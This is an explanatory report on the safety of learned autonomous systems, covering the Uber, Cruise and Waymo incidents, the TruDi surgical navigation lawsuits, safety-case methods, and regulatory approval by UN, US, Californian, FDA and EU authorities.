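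The operator, who was the remaining safeguard, had a television show streaming on her phone and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

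Uber had removed two other safeguards. It switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during tests because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In autumn 2017 it also reduced the number of operators per car from two to one. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre's track test with a dummy and a bicycle also ended in no collision or a much slower one.

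Uber had evidence of the main weaknesses before the crash. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for this hazard but had not designed the software to handle it. A staged crossing by a dummy with a bicycle could have exposed the changing classifications before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it seldom checked the videos.

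Uber's earlier crash reports would have been less useful, because none of the 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode involved the car hitting a pedestrian. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's car.

### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. According to Smart Cities Dive, the Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. It stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

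Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports that Exponent found Cruise's car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before they collided. Carrier Management (2024) lists three later errors: the car failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified which part of its body had struck her, and misjudged its own location. Together, these errors led the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

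Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after a minor collision because it clears the lane, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. The software determined whether anyone was there using a mistaken account of the impact, so the fallback depended on perception just when the collision had made perception least reliable.

Hazard analysis could have revealed this before the car entered service. In STPA, the method for finding unsafe commands, analysts ask when giving a command could cause harm. One obvious case for "pull over" is when a person is trapped beneath the car. Engineers could have tested that case with a soft mannequin. They could also have added a simple rule that if a tracked pedestrian disappears close to the car during an impact, the car must stay still until a person has checked.

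Such a rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic for no reason, but that is a much smaller harm than dragging someone. Blocked traffic was still a real problem, and Smart Cities Dive notes that complaints about stranded Cruise vehicles began almost as soon as the service started in 2022.

The public evidence is weaker than in the Tempe case because Cruise and its owner, General Motors, commissioned the investigation. A legal commentary from Stanford CIS (2024) points out that the published version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted. Outside engineers therefore cannot check every step from the sensor data to the decision to pull over.

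A companion report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, covers what the company told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but did not interview the officials. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on October 3. Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video, but poor internet connections probably interfered in three of the meetings, and nobody pointed out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24.

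### Waymo's closed freeways in 2026

Waymo began offering driverless rides to passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
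| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| June 17 | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| June 25 | Freeway service begins to resume; all the cars have new software by June 29 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three more entries |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles, with no final remedy |

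Waymo owns the recalled cars and updates their software itself, so they do not have to return to a garage, but it must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The filing for the June recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the entries to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A detection score would not reveal the second fault, because a car could detect the cones correctly and still drive between them.

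Waymo tried two sets of remedies before the autumn. After the April entries, it introduced operational measures for freeway closures, but seven cars entered closed lanes the following month. Its June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the next known entries began on October 1, citing the November filing.

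Engineers can replay the 13 entries into closed lanes from April and May to check whether new software avoids them. This tests known hazardous scenarios but gives little evidence of how the software would handle a closure with different cones, signs or traffic. Staging closures in many layouts, including some the developers had not seen, would have been a stronger test of the June remedy. The cars may also have driven more, since Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that the service area expanded in August. More driving could explain an increase in entries, but a fix that still let cars into closed lanes would be inadequate either way.

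The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes an earlier, weaker warning, in which six Waymo cars ended up on a coned-off road beside a freeway ramp. The first had pulled over there deliberately because it was not allowed on the freeway without a human driver, and others followed. The 2026 entries had a different cause, but again several cars made the same mistake within a short time, with five entries on April 19 and seven on May 18. Because the cars share software, one flaw can affect many of them in a single night, whereas human drivers make mistakes separately.

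CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited workers in the closed lanes and an incident in which a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates that incident to November 6, a day after three cars entered a closure near Burlingame. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market.

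Waymo says that the closed-lane entries in the November recall caused no collisions or injuries. This is limited reassurance because there were only 11 entries. Even if they were independent, the absence of collisions would be compatible at 95% confidence with a collision in up to 24% of such entries. A collision could also be severe, because the cars may be travelling at freeway speed towards people on foot.

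Waymo's crash comparison could not have revealed the problem, because it leaves out freeways and entries without contact. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling when California imposed the ban. A fleet can become safer on average while one rare situation remains dangerous.

The current remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, which shrinks the operational design domain until engineers understand the fault. Waymo took a similar approach to flooded roads in the spring. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

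A second November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and this one did follow a collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software by November 6, before it filed the recall.

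### School buses after the software fix

US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. In one case in Austin, a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

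The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the behaviour to an interaction between two functions. Waymo's cars already had a feature to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move out of the way.

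Each function has a sensible purpose, so testing them separately could miss the fault. A simulation that counted only collisions could miss it too, because a car can pass a stopped bus illegally without hitting anyone. The test would have to explicitly require the car to stay still until the bus's lights stop flashing, and engineers would have to repeat the test with every release.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. Its safety chief said the cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). The local school district had asked the company to stop operating during drop-off and pick-up hours. But CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles* reports that Austin issued its 20th citation after Waymo announced the fix.

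The August release may not explain every violation either. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations between May and November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo did not deploy the release widely until mid-September, so any earlier violation would have had another cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review came after the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. A better test would compare the number of violations with the number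 of stopped school buses the cars encountered.

### Surgical navigation and two lawsuits

No public investigation of a learned function in surgery compares with the NTSB's work in Tempe. The closest case is TruDi, the navigation system for sinus surgery whose reported malfunctions rose after its maker added machine learning. TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. If the displayed position is wrong, a surgeon who follows the screen correctly can injure an artery or the base of the skull.

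Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examines reports to the FDA and two lawsuits in Texas. Tangermann's *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim* gives more detail about the suits, which were still in progress in February 2026.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after the maker added AI | The reports exist, but nobody has confirmed the events in them |
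| At least ten people suffered injuries between late 2021 and November 2025 | Unconfirmed reports to the FDA |
| The system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments | An allegation in most of the injury reports |
| The AI contributed to two patients' strokes | Allegations in the lawsuits, which the maker denies |
| The maker set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology | An allegation in one lawsuit, which the maker denies |

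Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link between the AI and the injuries. Adverse event reports, including those on TruDi, cannot establish whether the AI caused the injuries. The alleged 80% goal is also hard to interpret without knowing what the developers measured. Finding the right instrument in 80% of images would be different from placing its tip within a millimetre in 80% of operations.

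Investigators would need the patient's scan, the position shown on the screen and independent evidence of where the instrument was. They could replay the data with the learned function switched off. If the error disappeared, the function probably caused it. Otherwise, they would look for another cause, such as a poor match between the scan and the patient's head. They would also need to establish whether the surgeon had other signs that the display was wrong.

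Recall records cover more devices but in less detail. Reuters describes a study that linked 60 FDA-authorised medical devices using AI to 182 recalls. About 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices under similar rules. This suggests problems often appear early in service. But the devices had many uses besides surgery, and the AI was not necessarily the reason for each recall.

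### Hindsight, selection and missing rates

Investigators know how an accident ended, which can make the warning signs seem clearer than they were. Suppose a team has 200 open safety concerns and one of them later leads to a death. In hindsight, that one looks like the obvious priority, even if ten others seemed equally urgent at the time. This objection applies less to the criticism of Uber than to most, because pedestrians often crossed away from crosswalks and the company trained its operators to expect them. It is less clear that the 2024 incident on the San Francisco ramp should have led Waymo to predict the freeway entries of 2026.

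Investigators' files also do not show how common each type of failure is, because investigators concentrate on deaths, unusual machines and events with good recordings. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation after a television station broadcast a video from Atlanta. A similar violation on an empty street might never have come to light. A company that records and discloses its mistakes can also look worse than one that does not.

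Accidents with several causes are hard to summarise. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. An attentive operator, Volvo's emergency braking or better path prediction might each have prevented the death. Attributing 60% of the crash to the operator and 40% to the software would therefore make no sense. Coding the crash only as operator error in a database would also hide the design choices that made safety depend so heavily on one person.

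Finally, a rate can't be calculated from a list of incidents without a measure of exposure. If Waymo's cars encountered 1,000 freeway closures between October 1 and November 9, the 11 entries would be about one for every 90 closures. If they encountered 100,000, the rate would be about one in 9,000. Comparing either rate with that of human drivers would require knowing how often people enter closed lanes. Even without a rate, the entries show that the June remedy did not eliminate the problem.

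## Safety cases and approval by regulators

Before a self-driving car or surgical robot enters service, someone has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. Developers increasingly present that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the three parts of a safety case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

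### A safety case for pedestrian crossings

Suppose a developer claims that, on streets in one city with a 50 km/h limit, its car fails to yield to a pedestrian at a marked crossing no more than once in 100,000 encounters. The claim names a place, a speed and a rate, so evidence could show that it is false. The argument divides it into three sub-claims: the car detects the pedestrian in time, decides to yield, and stops before the crossing. The developer then attaches evidence, with invented figures here:

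| Kind of evidence | Item | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A list of unsafe commands, such as no braking when a pedestrian steps out | Checks that the sub-claims cover the known ways to fail |
| Accident reports | Police records showing that many people are hit by turning cars | A reason to test turns as well as straight approaches |
| Data test | The detector finds 99.9% of labelled pedestrians within 50 metres | Support for timely detection |
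| Proof | A car at 50 km/h that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² stops within 31 metres | Support for stopping, if detection is early enough |
| Simulation | No failures in 300,000 encounters | A rate below one in 100,000 at 95% confidence, if the simulation is realistic |
| Rate in service | One failure in 500,000 encounters in another city | A rate below one in 100,000 at 95% confidence in that city |
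| Investigation | The findings on Uber's crash in Tempe | A test in which the detector keeps changing its mind about what a pedestrian is |

Suppose that delivery vans often park beside this city's crossings and hide pedestrians until the car is 15 metres away. Labellers drew boxes only around the pedestrians they could see in the test images, so failing to detect a hidden one never counted as a miss in the data test. The simulated streets had no parked vans, and the other city bans parking near crossings. Every item in the table is still correct, but the claim no longer follows from them. Safety engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater.

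The developer could respond by slowing the car to 30 km/h whenever something hides the edge of a crossing. At that speed it needs about 13 metres to stop. But the safety case would then need evidence for a new sub-claim, that the car detects when its view is blocked. The developer could also limit the claim to crossings with a clear view and keep the car away from all other crossings.

The conditions attached to a claim in a safety case are easy to overlook. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, an experimental driving model that accepts instructions in ordinary language. Part of the argument is that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions, such as an order to reverse towards a pedestrian, and accepts safe ones. The main claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use, but the stated context is a driving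 simulator with a camera as the only sensor. The claim therefore does not support using SimLingo on a real street.

### Three tests of acceptability

A safety case for a whole car also needs a threshold for "acceptably safe". One test is the absence of unreasonable risk, the car industry's usual definition of safety. Another is whether the cars cause less harm in total than human drivers do. A stricter test requires them to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver.

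These tests can disagree when total injuries fall but one group's risk rises. Consider these invented figures for a city, all for the same mileage:

| Injuries per year | Average drivers | Competent and careful drivers | Self-driving fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All road users | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Wheelchair users | 10 | 6 | 25 |

The fleet easily passes the test of total harm. It also does better than careful drivers overall, but wheelchair users are more than four times as likely to be injured as they would be with careful drivers. Whether the fleet passes the careful-driver test therefore depends on whether the test applies to the total or to each group. UN Regulation No. 157, which Nolte and colleagues quote, refers to the "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users. Read literally, this would let a gain for one group offset a loss to another.

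A reviewer applying the test of unreasonable risk could reject that trade because wheelchair users face more danger while other people get the benefit. The test allows this judgment but sets no numerical threshold for an unreasonable increase in risk. A defender of the total-harm test could reply that banning the fleet would prevent 15 injuries to wheelchair users but lead to 615 more injuries to other people. The developer may have better options than accepting the trade or withdrawing the fleet, such as improving wheelchair detection or avoiding certain streets until detection improves.

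Regulators also have to decide what a competent and careful driver would do. A proposal listed in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, would let manufacturers use a model of a reference driver, a description of good driving behaviour, or both. Manufacturers would have to explain their choice and account for national differences, but no approach would be presumed better. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement by comparing their cars with different reference drivers.

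### UL 4600 and Waymo's release decisions

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the US safety organisation UL, requires developers of autonomous products to write a safety case. It lists topics and common mistakes that the safety case has to address, and requires an assessment by someone independent of the development team. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular road tests.

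UL 4600 also requires measurements in service, called safety performance indicators, that can show when a claim is wrong. For the crossing claim, the indicator could be the number of failures to yield, which the developer can track without waiting for an injury. Five failures in the first 100,000 encounters would be strong evidence against the claim, since a car that just met the limit would have less than a 0.4% chance of five or more.

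In its published approach, Waymo considers hazards from the design of the car and its software, the way the car drives, and the operation of the service. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo links these hazards to acceptance criteria through indicators such as avoided incidents, completed journeys and compliance with driving rules. A separate credibility assessment examines whether the arguments, criteria and indicators are reasonable. Before deployment, the results for the acceptance criteria are only predictions.

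According to Kusano and colleagues, Waymo also compares collision avoidance tests with its other readiness methods, and a trend across them might change the scope or scale of driverless operations. For example, if simulation and supervised driving both showed a slight weakness with cyclists at night, each within its own limit, Waymo could approve the software for daytime use only. A single weighted score might hide this pattern, especially if the new release was much better at something common, such as following other cars.

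After release, Waymo checks whether the cars meet the measures it used to approve the release. This is useful because predictions can be wrong, as the 2026 recalls over closed freeway lanes showed. Waymo also has to use judgment when it weighs the criteria together, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it judged well without seeing the results for each release.

### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

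Critics of safety cases object that the developer who writes the case also wants to release the product. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft and its 14 crew in 2006, is the best-known example of this criticism. The people who prepared the safety case generally assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They missed serious fire hazards, and the inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

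The order of work can introduce a similar bias. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) cite warnings in other research that teams who collect evidence first tend to build the safety argument around it. For example, a team with millions of simulated miles may emphasise claims that simulation can support and say little about sensor faults. Loba and colleagues recommend developing the argument and the car together from the start. The team can then find gaps while there is still time to change the design or plan another test.

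Confidence in a safety case is also hard to quantify. If a claim depends on five independent sub-claims and the developer is 95% confident in each, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. The 95% figures may be rough judgements, because there is no test set for a statement such as "we have identified all the important hazards".

Even a small doubt can dominate the risk. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that the car fails at most once in 100,000 encounters, but that if this is wrong, the car fails once in 100. The expected failure rate could then be as high as

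0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

This is 11 failures in 100,000 encounters, eleven times the claimed limit. Almost all of this risk comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so more evidence about whether it is wrong would help much more than a slightly better detector.

Independent review is one response to these objections. An outside assessor has less reason to favour release and may question assumptions that the developer's team no longer notices. But if the developer pays the assessor and chooses which data to share, the review is less independent than it appears.

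Another response is to search deliberately for reasons the argument could fail. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby that makes these reasons, called defeaters, an explicit part of the safety case. Developers must either answer each defeater or accept it openly as a remaining risk. The aim is to reach a point where no credible new information would overturn the conclusion.

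Assurance 2.0 also distinguishes between kinds of reasoning step. In the crossing example, the developer uses pedestrians in test images as a substitute for pedestrians on the street, and must support this step with a claim that the two groups are alike in the ways that matter. A reviewer can then look for kinds of pedestrians missing from the images, and might notice that none are behind parked vans.

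The method does not remove the bias entirely, because a team could fill its safety case with weak objections that it already knows how to answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias, residual doubts and measuring confidence remain problems. They propose a more systematic search that considers people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment during requirements, testing and deployment. Reviewers then have 18 combinations to check, but they still have to think of the defeaters themselves.

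### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on June 24, 2026, with the same technical requirements. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle software company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the two belong to different legal systems. Countries can write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own laws, whether they approve vehicles in advance or let manufacturers certify them. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's approvals.

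Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. Once the regulation is in force, a manufacturer will still need a national authority to approve its car (electrive, *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

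The rules have four main parts:

- **Safety management.** Manufacturers need a system for managing safety from development through to service, with regular internal and external audits. An audit might reveal, for example, that nobody is watching the videos of test drivers, as happened at Uber. It would not show whether the car can detect a child.
- **Safety case.** Manufacturers must use claims, arguments and evidence to show that the car poses no unreasonable risk. They also have to define its operational design domain.
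- **Credible tests.** The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Authorities assess whether the test environments are suitable and can require demonstrations or further tests.
- **Monitoring in service.** Manufacturers must monitor their cars, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what they learn to update their hazard analysis. Each car also needs a data recorder.

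*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the January draft by the law firm Sidley, quotes a driving requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The draft contained no numerical performance limits. According to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

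This approach suits learned software because developers could train a car to pass a fixed set of tests without making it safer in other situations. It also leaves more to the authority's judgement, so two countries could reach different conclusions about the same safety case. A guidance document should make decisions more consistent, but the UN forum will not vote on it until March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

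Monitoring also depends on finding signs of danger before people get hurt. A European Commission presentation from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, reported tests of possible indicators on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Both results are promising, but an indicator based on following distance would not reveal that a car drives past stopped school buses.

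End-to-end driving systems add to reviewers' difficulties because their decisions are hard to trace. In October, Japan told the drafting group that it is also hard to reproduce these systems' behaviour or find the cause of an accident. It proposed identifying the main problems before deciding whether the systems need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group has asked for permission to prepare further amendments to both sets of rules, with final drafts due by January 2029.

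### Federal and Californian oversight

The US federal government doesn't approve car models before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls. Sidley notes that the United States still has no federal regulation specific to automated driving and thinks it will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. Federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case fits that requirement poorly because reviewers have to judge it as a whole.

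NHTSA therefore relies heavily on information from cars already on the road. In 2026, it sought approval to simplify its crash-reporting requirements and extend them for three years. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and roadworks. The public can comment until at least July 31, 2027, so the updated guidance may not be finished for some time.

California requires companies to get a permit before they test or deploy self-driving cars on public roads. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. Companies that want to carry paying passengers also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. These stages let officials consider a company's experience with test drivers before they allow driverless cars. The department can also restrict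 a permit quickly, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

The difference between state and federal practice may narrow. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. This would be simpler for manufacturers. But if the framework removed state permits without adding federal approval, no US authority would examine a driverless car before it entered service.

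### FDA routes for surgical robots

Most surgical robots reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the old one.

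This comparison works well for a teleoperated robot with a slightly different wrist joint, because bench tests can show whether the joint is as strong and accurate as the old one. It is harder to justify for a robot that plans its own stitches. With the earlier robot, a surgeon chooses the path, so a learned planner raises a new question about what happens when the software chooses badly.

Critics of 510(k) clearance also worry about long chains of comparisons, in which each device is judged equivalent to the one before it. If each new robot caused 5% more complications than its predecessor, the difference would be too small for a typical study to detect, but after ten generations the complication rate would be 63% higher.

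A novel device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, which does not require an existing device for comparison. The FDA evaluates the device's benefits and risks and sets controls for that type of device. Manufacturers of later products can use the device for comparison in 510(k) submissions. The FDA authorised CMR Surgical's Versius, a teleoperated robot, for gallbladder removal through the De Novo route in 2024.

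Devices in the highest risk class normally need premarket approval. The manufacturer must provide enough scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective. A robot that stitches blood vessels without a surgeon's control might need this approval, although the FDA would decide based on the robot's intended use and risks.

### Approving changes to a learned model in advance

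Retraining a model can change how a device behaves, so a significant update may need a new FDA submission. Since 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to ask the FDA to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

Suppose a robot uses learned software to locate blood vessels. The manufacturer's plan might allow it to retrain the software with images from more hospitals, provided that the retrained software misses no more vessels than the previous version in patients from any hospital in the test. If the new version passed, the manufacturer could release it without another submission. The manufacturer could not use the plan to let the robot cut by itself, because that would change the robot's intended use.

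Such a plan makes it easier to correct known weaknesses quickly. But the FDA approves the test before seeing the new model, so a harmful update could get through if the test is poor, for example if it reuses the same patients' images every time.

After sale, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. The deadline is five working days for some events that need urgent action to protect the public. These reports may lead to a recall.

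### European rules for surgical robots

In the EU, a surgical robot needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess products. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines technical documents and clinical evidence. The assessment is stricter for devices in higher risk classes. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone dies or unexpectedly suffers a serious decline in health.

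The EU Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, but some devices certified under the older rules can stay on the market if they meet certain conditions. The deadline is December 31, 2027 for the highest-risk devices and many implants, and December 31, 2028 for most others. A hospital may therefore be using one robot assessed under the new rules and another assessed under the old ones.

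The EU's AI Act adds requirements for data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body, as a robot with learned control of its instruments would. Under the original law, these requirements would apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028.

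### What each regulator sees before approval

| Authority | Before the product enters service | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| National authority using UN Regulation No. 185 | Audits, a safety case, test results and evidence that the tests are credible | Reports of safety-relevant events |
| NHTSA | No approval; the manufacturer certifies the car | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| California | Permit applications and experience from earlier stages of testing | Reports, with the power to restrict or suspend permits |
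| FDA | A comparison with an existing device, or fuller evidence for a novel one | Adverse event reports and recalls |
| EU notified body | Quality-system audits, technical documents and clinical evidence | Repeat audits and safety reports |

A driving authority that uses the UN rules will see a broader argument than the FDA usually sees in a 510(k) submission. The argument includes how the company manages safety and how it will monitor its cars. The FDA's review is more closely tied to a particular intended use. It normally includes results from patients for the riskiest devices, but most 510(k) submissions contain no clinical trial.

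A robotaxi company applying to enter a new city can also submit its record from other cities, and the regulator can ask how well those cities represent the new one. The first reviewers of a stitching robot would have no such record, so restrictions on early use and careful monitoring would matter even more.
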